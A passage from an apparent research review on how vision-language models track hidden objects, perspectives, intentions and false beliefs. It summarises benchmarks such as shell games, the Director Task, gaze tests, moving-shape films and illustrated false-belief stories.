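GPT-6 Sol gives the clearest comparison because the same model guessed when it answered directly and was mostly right when it reasoned first. But Gemini 3 Pro reasoned too and still invented swaps, so reasoning alone is not enough. The newer models must also have perceived the swaps much better.

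GPT-6.1's score on the filmed games is also hard to attribute to memorized answers. When Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos horizontally, which changes many of the answers, the model still scored 91.3%, but Molmo2 lost all of its advantage on the filmed games.

A constant error rate per swap can't explain how poorly Claude Opus 5.5 did on long games. Under the formula above, 96% accuracy after five swaps means reading nearly 99% of swaps correctly, which would give about 88% after 16. The model scored 34%. The five-swap score comes from only 50 videos, but even GPT-6 Sol's lower score on those videos would imply about 61% after 16. Claude may make more errors per swap in longer videos, or lose its place in its own list.

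Open models that take no extra steps were still at chance in October 2026, but Yang and colleagues found a way to help them without training. A separate program, SAM 2.1, follows each cup through the video and labels it with a number. The vision-language model identifies the number of the cup the ball was under just after the performer hid it. It then gets the final order of the cups as text, without seeing the video again. With this procedure, Qwen3-VL-32B solved every VET-Bench game, and its score on the filmed games rose from 35.5% to 52.3%. The same procedure lowered GPT-6.1's score on the filmed games from 92.5% to 71.0%. The tracker sometimes lost a cup when hands crossed in front of it, and GPT-6.1 was better at following the cups by itself.

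### A model that carries the state forward

Ye and colleagues asked whether a model could track the ball without writing anything down. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and changed how it retains information from earlier frames.

In an attention layer, each token draws on earlier tokens through stored vectors called keys and values. A standard layer computes these vectors from its input, so they don't include the layer's own output for that token. If the fourth attention layer computes where the ball is after the first swap, only a deeper layer can use that result to process the second swap. Each result therefore has to move to deeper layers as the game goes on, and Qwen3.5-4B has only eight attention layers. Its other 24 layers carry information forward but, in their standard form, can't track permutations either.

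In the modified model, RecurrentVLM, each attention layer recomputes the keys and values from its own output after every pair of frames, which covers a quarter of a second. For one layer, this gives

$$z_t = f(x_t,\, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for frame pair $t$ and $z_t$ is its output. The fourth layer can now take its own last result and update it with the current swap, so the number of updates grows with the length of the video.

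Ye and colleagues trained this model and an unmodified one on the same games. The training set included cup and card videos with up to eight swaps, and a simpler shell game with up to 30 swaps, each shown as a single image. In both formats, the models had to name the ball's position after every frame pair or image and again at the end. Both models then solved all of VET-Bench with one-word answers and no chain of thought, which confirms that a standard transformer can learn five-swap games.

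Only RecurrentVLM could handle longer sequences of swaps. It scored 91% on videos with 16 swaps, twice as many as in its longest training example, while the unmodified model scored 37%. On image sequences with 50 swaps, RecurrentVLM scored 99% and the unmodified model 38%. At 100 swaps, RecurrentVLM still scored 84%. It needed the step-by-step feedback to learn the task. When Ye and colleagues trained it on final answers alone, it guessed, as the model Liu and Lee trained had.

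To see where each model held the ball's position, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a layer's output. In the unmodified model, the first layer from which a probe could read the position moved one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps. After about ten swaps, the model had no deeper layers left. In RecurrentVLM, a probe could read the position after the fourth attention layer throughout a 100-swap game, with an average accuracy of about 95%.

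A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also replaced the stored keys and values midway through one game with those from another game. After the swap, 98% of the answers switched to fit the other game, so the model was relying on the stored state to answer.

### Keeping track of ordinary events

A shell game is an artificial task with one kind of event. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) covers more activities in its benchmark, VSTAT. The 834 clips come from YouTube, the researchers' own recordings and computer animation. A viewer might have to count the pages someone turns, work out what word a person is typing or say which basketball player took each shot. The researchers wrote the 1,500 questions so that no single frame or short stretch of video gives the answer.

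People scored 90.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, about 44%. These scores combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with partial credit for numerical answers that come close. Gemini was only modestly better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, and all the open models did worse than that program. More reasoning didn't help Gemini, which scored 44.4% when set to reason briefly and 43.9% when set to reason at length.

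Gemini samples video at about one frame per second, so it might have missed short events. Yu and colleagues tested this on five-second animations by repeating every frame five times, which kept each event on screen for at least a second. The score rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%.

The researchers then replaced the video with a written account of what happened. In one animation, a die rolls across a surface, and the question is how often a certain face lands on the bottom. The account lists the visible faces and the direction of each roll. Gemini answered perfectly from these accounts, but it did little better than guess on videos longer than ten seconds.

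Yu and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Their study of Gemini's written reasoning supports this, since more than half of its failures began with a misidentified event. Many others came from confusing similar-looking people or objects. In a volleyball clip, Gemini detected each touch of the ball but gave the same player a new shirt number each time. Less often, it identified a swap correctly but still got the ball's position afterwards wrong.

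However, the accounts replace more than eyesight, because their writers have already divided the motion into separate events and left out everything irrelevant, as v-HUB's annotators did when they described funny clips. Yu and colleagues could write such accounts for only a few simple animations, and an account of a basketball game would be far longer and harder to write.

They also gave the problem to coding agents, which could write programs to analyse the video. On a sample of 39 questions, Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 37.6%. Always giving the most common answers would have scored 50.8%.

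All these models are older than the ones that solved the five-swap shell games, so the VSTAT scores may be out of date. But a model that solves the shell game may still fail to keep track of everyday objects. Yang and colleagues also used a set of 1,845 questions about real videos, such as how often an object disappears and for how long. GPT-6.1, which had solved all of VET-Bench, scored 52.5% on these questions, where guessing would give about 30%. A written timeline from the tracking program raised its score to 57.7%.

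### Magic tricks

In a shell game, the viewer knows that the ball is under a cup and that the cups will move. A magician hides the action itself from the audience and often from the camera, so the viewer has to work out first that something happened and then what it was.

*FunQA*, the collection of surprising videos that supplied some of the clips in v-HUB, includes 1,672 clips of magic. Models had to find the moment of the trick and explain why it seemed impossible. For some test clips, they also had to explain how the magician did it. Ten people looked at eight evenly spaced frames from each of 40 of these clips, and on average they judged 94% of the clips impossible to explain from those frames.

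Most of the models from 2023 and 2024 could not give a time for the trick. TimeChat, a model built to locate events in time, chose periods that overlapped with the right ones by 6% on average, compared with 21% for random guesses.

*MMR-V*, a later benchmark by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), includes a question about a magician who has two lighters hidden in his hand. The lighters are visible in only a few frames, and a model has to find those frames to explain the trick, although the question is about a different part of the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best model score on the whole benchmark, 64.3%, where guessing would give about 10%. People scored 86% on a sample of the questions.

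The models' written reasoning suggests why they missed such details. Only about a tenth of it dealt with what was in the video. Much of the rest compared the answer options, and many models hardly looked beyond the frames mentioned in the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, spent more of their reasoning on other frames.

The answer options probably helped too, since the model can look for what an option mentions, such as lighters in the hand. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 of the questions without options, it got 17% right. It scored 59% on a multiple-choice version, even though the wrong options included its own earlier mistakes.

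### Events that the camera misses

Sometimes no frame shows the important event, and the viewer has to infer it from what came before and after. *Black Swan* (2024) tests this with 1,655 short clips, mostly of accidents and other mishaps, with some pranks. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman. The model is given the beginning and end of each clip and must choose what happened in the middle from three options. Many of the wrong options are guesses that people made after seeing only the beginning and withdrew when they saw the end.

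With the middle of the video missing, GPT-4o chose correctly 65.1% of the time and people 90.0%. With the whole video and a similar set of questions, the scores were 79.3% and 95.3%. GPT-4o therefore had trouble even with the whole video, and losing the middle seems to have lowered its score more than people's. The researchers also gave a weaker model, LLaVA-Video, human descriptions of the beginning and end. This raised its score on 150 questions from 58.6% to 65.0%, and adding a human comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%. Better perception helped, but the model remained more than 20 points below people. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

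### Perception, serial computation or both

The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that models fail at state tracking because they misperceive events, while Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of serial computation, meaning steps that each depend on the last. The two groups studied different kinds of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes out its reasoning, so it can perform as many steps in sequence as it needs, and its errors come mostly from misperceiving the video. The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B had to answer immediately, and the probes indicate that it encoded each swap but could not combine the swaps to track the ball. In 50-swap image sequences, a probe at the fourth attention layer identified the current swap perfectly, but identified the ball's position only 34–38% of the time, close to chance.

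With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol scored 97% on 50-swap games when each swap was a single image, but 78% on videos with only 16 swaps. It can evidently keep track of a long series of swaps, so most of its errors on video probably come from misreading the motion. Claude Opus 5.5 did badly on both the image games (40%) and the videos (34%), so motion can't be its only difficulty.

Current models are already good at still images, so perception here means noticing what changes between frames. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found them all strong at recognising, counting and reading things in pictures. Following motion involves more than one skill. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that improved models' running counts of events in real videos by about four points, but on the shell game the trained model still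 did no better than guessing, with 33% correct compared with 31% before.

Correct information in text doesn't always override a model's mistaken reading of a video. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every cup game correctly when Yang and colleagues gave it the correct final positions as text, but its score fell to 38% when they added the video.

Tests of hidden objects are also incomplete because the question names the object to follow. Viewers of a prank aren't told to watch the foot behind the scale, and a model monitoring for misconduct usually won't know in advance which object matters. Tests with magic tricks come closer to these conditions, where the models' tendency to look only at the frames mentioned in the question would be a serious weakness.

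Questions about false beliefs also require a model to remember earlier states. In the Sally-Anne task, the model has to update the marble's location when Anne moves it and remember where Sally last saw it, because that is where she will look. RecurrentVLM's design may make the earlier location harder to remember. After training on the Perception Test, it did better than the unmodified model on several kinds of question about the state after an action, but its score on the order of events fell from 77.6% to 69.9%. Ye and colleagues explain that the model keeps the latest state at the expense of earlier details.

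## Laboratory tests of perspective and intention

A model that has followed every event in a video still has to work out which events each character saw. Psychologists call this skill perspective-taking and distinguish two levels. Level 1 is working out what another person can see, and level 2 is working out how it looks from that person's position. Suppose a card lies on a table between two people, and one sees a 6 on it. That person needs only level 1 to know that the other can see the card, but needs level 2 to know that the other sees a 9.

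Researchers have adapted several of psychology's tests of perspective and intention for vision-language models. Most of these tests use blocks, cards or moving shapes, which offer fewer clues than the faces, captions and familiar situations in jokes. Unlike story-based belief tests, they also don't require memory for past events.

### The Director Task

In the Director Task, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots. Some slots are closed on the director's side, so only the participant can see what is in them. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a closed slot, so the director must mean a different one. Reaching for the hidden candle is an egocentric error, which means answering from one's own view when the question depends on someone else's. In a 2004 study, adults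 reached for the hidden object 24% of the time, and children of about six did so 52% of the time.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for nine models. Its computer-generated pictures show coloured blocks on a table, with a director on the far side. In one scene, the model sees a small, a medium and a large block, but a partition hides the large one from the director, who says "move the largest block to the right". The right choice is the medium block, because it is the largest one the director can see.

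Each model answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes. In one, it had to identify the blocks the director can see. In another, it was given the director's instruction and had to choose which block to move, without a chain of thought. In the last, it had to do both, writing down what the director could see before choosing a block. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12.

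| | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after the visibility question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

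Nearly all of the 12.0% comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which chose correctly every time. The other eight models together made one correct choice in 96 attempts. Random picks among the three blocks would be right a third of the time, so these models were not guessing. Across all nine models, 78% of the choices were the hidden block. Gemini 3 Pro did no better than chance in the shell game, so judging a line of sight in a still picture is evidently a different skill from following moving objects.

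Zhang and colleagues ran two checks on seven of the models. In one they removed the partition, and in the other they moved the director to the model's side of the table. Both changes made the largest block in the picture the right choice, and every model chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes. The models could therefore find the largest block and understood the instruction. But a model that ignored the director would also pass both, so the checks don't explain why the models chose the hidden block in the original scenes.

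The paper also compares the models with people by subtracting each model's score for moving the block from its score for reporting what the director sees. The models' average gap is 59 points. In published studies, the gap is about 44 points for adults and between 59 and 72 for children and teenagers. According to the abstract, the models err "like children rather than adults". This measure can mislead. Kimi K2.6's gap of 42 points is close to the adult figure only because the model did badly on both tasks.

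### Asking about the director's view

The improvement from 12.0% to 59.3% suggests that many of the models could work out the director's view but did not use it until asked about it. Two months later, a group that included several of the same researchers found the opposite effect in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The study used 160 scenes with three or four numbered blocks, in which a partition always hides the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model must give the number of the block it will move. The main comparison uses two prompts that are identical except that one first asks which blocks the director can see. The models reasoned at a medium setting and answered each prompt five times per scene, giving 800 replies per model for each prompt.

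The table shows the percentage of replies in which the model chose the hidden block and the percentage in which it chose correctly. In the last column of each group, the prompt includes the visibility question and a statement that the director doesn't know about the hidden block and isn't referring to it.

| | Hidden: not asked | Hidden: asked | Hidden: asked, knowledge stated | Correct: not asked | Correct: asked | Correct: asked, knowledge stated |
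|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 90.6 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 | 90.8 | 6.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 | 60.3 | 7.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 | 91.1 | 46.8 | 96.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 | 36.0 | 7.9 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | – | 86.3 | 87.9 | – |
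| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 86.8 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 43.9 |

When asked the visibility question, the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, and Qwen3.8-27B chose it 17 points more often. The question made no clear difference to Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, answered only the version with the visibility question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

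The models that changed their choices had usually answered the visibility question correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra answered it correctly in more than 90% of its replies, yet nearly always went on to choose the hidden block. Without the question, the same model chose correctly 91% of the time, which suggests that it does not generally ignore what the director sees.

Guo and colleagues argue that asking a model about the director's view changes how it interprets the request that follows. They compare this to a finding from survey research. People who have just answered a question about their relationship may take a question about their life as a whole to mean everything except the relationship. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. The prompt also tells the model that it can see every block.

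Several variations support this explanation. When the first question was how many blocks were on the table, rather than what the director could see, the rate at which the GPT models chose the hidden block changed by at most 5.4 points, so asking just any question first isn't enough. When the second question was which number the director meant, asking about visibility first raised the rate by at most 3.6 points. Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered it by 12 to 76 points. GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block 63% of the time with that wording, which suggests that misreading the request isn't its only difficulty.

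Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning is more direct evidence. Qwen interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39% of its reasoning traces with the visibility question, compared with 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 replies where it chose the hidden block after the visibility question, it had correctly reasoned that the director couldn't see that block. Without the question, it chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of those cases it wrongly reasoned that the director could see it. A model can therefore choose the hidden block because it misjudges the line of sight or because it misreads the request, and a score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

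### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. When the prompt first asked about visibility, the model chose correctly in 83% of Zhang and colleagues' scenes and in 80% of Guo and colleagues' replies. Without that question, it scored 0% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 93% in Guo and colleagues' study.

Reasoning most likely explains the difference. Without the visibility question, the model in the August study had to choose a block before writing anything, and it chose from its own view. The question made it first write down what the director could see, and that text became part of the input for its choice. In the October study, the model could work out what the director could see before answering, even when it wasn't asked. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 751 of 800 traces without the question and in all 800 with it. The question therefore added little to the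 reasoning, and its main remaining effect was to make the request easier to misread.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation by running the same prompts with and without reasoning. The two studies also differ in their scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which difference matters. Sampling error can't explain the difference in results, because a model that is right 93% of the time would almost never fail in all 12 scenes.

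### Knowing a perspective and using it

When a model correctly reports what another person sees but then acts wrongly, researchers often say that it knows what the person sees but doesn't use that knowledge. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) examines a similar gap in games where agents signal through movement.

Guo and colleagues' results show that this description can be wrong. A speaker can refer to something out of sight, such as a block they saw before the partition went up. In Keysar's experiments, the procedure made clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game. The basic prompt in the October study doesn't specify this, so a model that chooses the hidden block could be making a defensible guess about the director's meaning. The six GPT models initially combined a correct report with a choice of the hidden block in 11% to 83% of replies. This fell to less than 1%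 once the prompt stated what the director knew and was referring to.

Even with the statement, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the wrong block almost half the time, usually the visible block with the largest number painted on it. That error is a misunderstanding of "largest" and is unrelated to perspective. Muse Glimmer-30B still chose the hidden block in 18% of replies, each time after reporting that the director could see it, so it had misjudged the line of sight.

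In the August study, Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to reporting the director's view correctly but failing to use it. After the visibility question, it got the view right in eight scenes but chose the right block in only two. However, the scenes didn't specify what the director knew, so the model may have interpreted the request as the GPT models did in October.

Misreading what the person meant is a less plausible explanation for errors in an earlier version of the task. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a four-by-four grid and told the models that the person opposite wanted "a specific item for them that they can see", which ruled out a request for a hidden object. On requests with words such as "topmost" or "leftmost", OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object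 fitted the description, but only 37% of the time when one did. The same pattern appeared when text grids replaced the pictures, which suggests that difficulty interpreting the images wasn't the main cause.

"Knows but does not use" still fairly describes some behaviour. GPT-5.5 reported the director's view correctly in eight of Zhang and colleagues' scenes but never chose the right block when it had to choose at once. Its success after the visibility question shows that it could use the director's view once that view was written down, but it did not work out the view unprompted. This failure is narrower than being unable to reason about other people, but it could still matter wherever a model has to act quickly without being reminded to consider what someone else can see.

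With the scale photograph, too, asking first whether Nicholson can see the foot could change a model's answer about what he believes, so a test would have to ask about his belief both with and without that question first.

### Judging where someone is looking

The director's position is easy to see, and Prunty and colleagues' prompt marks the blocked cells, but in a photograph a viewer often has to work out what someone is looking at from their head and eyes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025) with 900 photographs of an actor looking at one of two to four objects on a table, varying the camera angle, the objects and the distance between them. People chose the right object 91% of the time, compared with about 42% expected from guessing. Of the 111 models, 94 did no better than guessing.

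Five of the better models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right about half the time. They did worse when the objects were closer together, but were little affected by which objects were on the table or how the question was phrased. This suggests they used some information about direction. The researchers suspect that the models relied on the direction of the actor's head and ignored the eyes. Head direction would be enough to tell that Nicholson is facing away from Obama, but not to notice a glance into one of the mirrors.

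All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Evidence from May 2026 is somewhat better. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang and Vuillecard (2026) found that vision-language models remained far behind specialised programs at locating exactly what a person is looking at. They were much closer on social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other. Further training on gaze tasks narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

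### How a scene looks from the other side

Level 2 also requires the viewer to rotate the scene mentally. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) photographed a toy monkey on the far side of a card and asked what the monkey sees on it. If the camera sees "81", the correct answer is "18". The other options are "81" (the egocentric error), a similar-looking number and an unrelated number.

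The 103 models, most of them open-weight, averaged 9.0% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave the egocentric answer 76% of the time. The best model scored 33.9%.

The researchers tested the component skills separately on 24 of the models. These models averaged 90.4% when asked only whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They averaged 26.1%, about chance, when they had to rotate the characters without considering anyone's view. On the full task, they averaged 10.3%.

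Poor rotation can't explain the last figure. A model that could detect that the monkey's view was different, but couldn't work out what the monkey saw, could rule out the camera's view and guess among the other three options, which would make it right 33% of the time. The models that answered "81" had usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the monkey's view was different, so they again failed to use information they could report.

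However, the test's answer key conflicts with the description of its photographs. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with its printed side towards the camera and the monkey facing its back. A viewer in the monkey's position would see a blank card, or mirror writing if the print showed through. The answer key instead gives what a viewer would see if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. If the photographs match the description, the key is wrong for many questions, which partly explains the low scores.

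Prunty and colleagues found a similar weakness in a clearer set-up. They showed models a room from above, with a person standing in it and one or two letters or numbers on the floor. They turned the person to face different directions and asked the models what the person saw. GPT-4o-mini identified the symbol 82% of the time when the person's view was close to the model's own, and 7% of the time when the views were nearly opposite. On harder questions about which of two symbols the person saw on their left or right, o3's accuracy fell from 77% to 31%.

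On several of the tasks, o3 and the smaller o4-mini did better when the two views were the same or exactly opposite than at angles in between. A simple rule such as "swap left and right if the person faces me" would produce this pattern, because it works at 180 degrees and fails at 90. People, by contrast, stay accurate at every angle but take longer as the angle grows, as if they were turning the scene in their minds.

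### Intentions in moving shapes

A viewer of the scale photograph also has to recognize that Obama has a goal. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people attribute intentions even to triangles and circles moving around in a film. Such films are useful for testing models because they contain no faces or speech, so a viewer has to infer any intention from the movement.

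The other half of Zhang and colleagues' study used 12 of these films, each about 20 seconds long. In four, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other; in four, one chases or follows the other; and in four, the triangles drift at random. The models received each film as 16 numbered stills in a single image and described the action in their own words. Three language models scored, from 0 to 5, how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

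For the films with coaxing, mocking and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.31. In a 2002 study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 3.08, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had a perfect score on the Director Task, scored 2.92. Grok 4.3 scored 1.00, meaning it described little more than movement.

This comparison overstates what the test can show. The people in the 2002 study watched moving films, while the models saw one still for every 1.25 seconds of film. Human raters scored the people's descriptions, while language models scored the models' descriptions. These language-model judges agreed with human scores on 14 published examples, but Zhang and colleagues had no human score the models' descriptions. The prompt also didn't mention thoughts or intentions, so a model that detected the trickery but described the film literally would get a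 low score.

The models also may not have been interpreting the movement at all. When the researchers reversed the order of the stills for four of the nine models, the average score of those four fell only from 2.65 to 2.56, even though coaxing played backwards should look like something else. A single still from the middle of each film was enough for a score of 1.96. Much of what the models wrote about intentions seems to have come from the look of the scene, perhaps because two triangles in a box are familiar from a famous psychology experiment.

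### Helping and hindering

Free descriptions are hard to score, so other studies ask directly what each shape is trying to do. An early example, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023), used 24 pictures of a grid in which a red figure has ten steps to reach a star. A blue figure pushes or pulls boxes, either to clear the way or to block it. The models rated how far blue was trying to help or hinder red, and the researchers measured how well these ratings predicted people's. One person's ratings predicted the group's with a coefficient of 0.93, where 0 would mean no relationship. The best model reached 0.19, and Claude 3 Opus scored −0.25, so it tended to rate blue as helping when people thought it was hindering. The models also made mistakes counting the boxes, though no picture had more than three, so it is unclear how much the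 test revealed about their grasp of intentions.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used animations with more realistic physics. Two shapes of different strengths push objects around a space with walls. The shapes may cooperate, ignore each other, compete for an object or get in each other's way. The viewer chooses each shape's goal from 36 possibilities and says whether the two are friendly, neutral or adversarial. People identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably worse, and the correlation between its judgements and people's was below 0.6.

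Competition was especially difficult to recognize. When two shapes pull on the same object, all three move together, much as they would if the shapes were friends carrying it. To tell the difference, a viewer has to notice that the object moves less smoothly than it would if both shapes were pulling it toward the same place.

Ying and colleagues also wrote a program, SIMPLE, that infers intentions by simulation. It proposes a hypothesis $h$ about both shapes' goals, their relationship and their strengths, simulates what would happen if $h$ were true, and compares the result with the film:

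$$P(h \mid s^{1:T}) \propto P(h)\,\exp\!\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert\right)$$

Here $s^t$ is the observed state of the scene at time $t$, $\hat{s}^t$ is the simulated state, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A larger difference between the states makes the hypothesis less probable. The program then looks for a stretch of film that its simulation got wrong and uses that stretch to propose a better hypothesis. In the tug-of-war, a simulation in which both shapes want the object in the same corner would move it there more smoothly than in the film, so the program lowers the probability that the shapes are friends.

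SIMPLE's judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. SIMPLE has a large advantage over Gemini because it receives the exact position of every shape and includes a simulator of the same small world. Its success shows that the films contain enough information to identify most of the goals, but not that a general model would need simulation to do well.

Better visual perception alone might not have enabled models of that period to infer intentions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) describes a system that converts a scene into symbols and then calculates which goals are probable. When the researchers kept the symbols but had a language model judge the probabilities instead, the system did no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

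### Are models better at intentions than perspectives?

Gao, Li and colleagues claimed in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (2024) that models were good at reading intentions and bad at taking perspectives. They tested 37 models on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 pictures, mostly of ambiguous everyday situations, and asks what someone is trying to do. PerspectBench has 241 items in which a doll looks at a group of cans from one side, and the model has to work out how the cans look to the doll.

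Every model beat the 25% chance level on IntentBench, where GPT-4o came close to human performance, but none beat the 29% chance level on PerspectBench. Larger models scored higher on IntentBench but not on PerspectBench, and models' scores on the two tests were almost unrelated. Gao and colleagues suggested that a model can infer intentions from learned associations between situations and behaviour, while perspective-taking requires an internal model of the scene that these systems might never acquire in their current form.

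They also noted that the difference might come from the pictures, since IntentBench resembles the ordinary photographs in training data, while PerspectBench resembles a laboratory experiment. The follow-up study *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* reduces this problem by asking several kinds of question about the same real-world image. The skills ranked in roughly the same order of difficulty for its 61 models as for people, except that level-2 perspective-taking still did not fit this order.

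The results from 2026 support only part of the original claim. Level-2 tasks remained difficult for the models that Wang and colleagues and Prunty and colleagues tested. But level 1 is no longer a general weakness, since Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score and GPT-6 Astra made only two errors in 800 replies. Gao and colleagues had tested only level 2, so these scores don't contradict their measurements, but they make it harder to argue that such models can't represent another person's view at all.

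The evidence for the claim about intentions is weaker. Without everyday scenery to suggest what someone wants, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below people on Ying and colleagues' animations, and all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored below typical adults on the triangles. Gemini 3 Pro even reversed the pattern, scoring perfectly on the Director Task but only moderately on the triangles. The high scores on IntentBench may therefore depend a good deal on familiar situations, as Gao and colleagues themselves suspected. Neither the level-2 tests nor the tests with moving shapes included GPT-6 Astra or any other model of its generation.

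## False-belief tests with pictures and simulated homes

The Sally-Anne task tests whether a viewer can keep track of a character's belief after a change the character didn't see has made it false. Until 2024, most evidence on whether models can do this came from written stories. In 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist, suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models. In his tests, GPT-4 solved about 75% of false-belief tasks, roughly as many as six-year-olds do, according to Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* Ullman's small alterations to these stories, such as making the popcorn bag transparent, suggested instead that models had learned what the stories usually look like.

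Most visual tests still give a good deal of written information about who saw what. Pictures and videos had seemed to offer a better test because the viewer would have to work this out.

### Illustrated stories in several turns

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from 39 illustrated stories that psychologists use with children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories on the same patterns and drew the pictures. The researchers checked everything by hand and revised about 567 of the 844 pictures, some of which showed stray text, duplicated characters or the answer. The benchmark has 591 stories and 1,976 open-ended questions. The model being tested receives each story in parts and answers questions along the way. It gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly.

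In one story, Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car. While she queues, he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised. The last of the five questions is why he is surprised.

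A good answer must explain that Leo thought his mother had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that the robots had sold out. This requires reasoning about a second-order belief, because Leo is wrong about what his mother believes he wants. The most common mistake was to answer that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind, which gives Leo knowledge that only the reader has.

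The table shows the percentage of stories answered entirely correctly. In 399 stories, the text contains all the information needed, so the researchers tested models on these both with and without the pictures. The other 192 can't be answered without the pictures.

| | Text is enough: no pictures | Text is enough: pictures | Second-order belief and desire: no pictures | Second-order belief and desire: pictures | Pictures needed |
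|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1 | 81.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7 | 86.5 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 82.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 35.4 |

A story counts as correct only if every question about it is answered correctly, which makes the gaps look large. Stories have 3.34 questions on average, so if errors are independent, Claude Opus 4.7's score of 93% of stories corresponds to about 98% of individual questions, and people's 76% corresponds to about 92%. On stories mainly about belief, Claude scored 98% and people scored 84%.

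The human scores come from eight unpaid volunteers, some of whom overthought simple stories, missed details or gave answers too short to earn credit. That is not enough to conclude that Claude understands these stories better than adults do. The human score of 25% on the second-order stories probably means two successes in eight attempts. The model scores on these stories are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that there were only 21 of them, so Claude's fall from 57% to 29% when it saw the pictures would be a difference of six stories.

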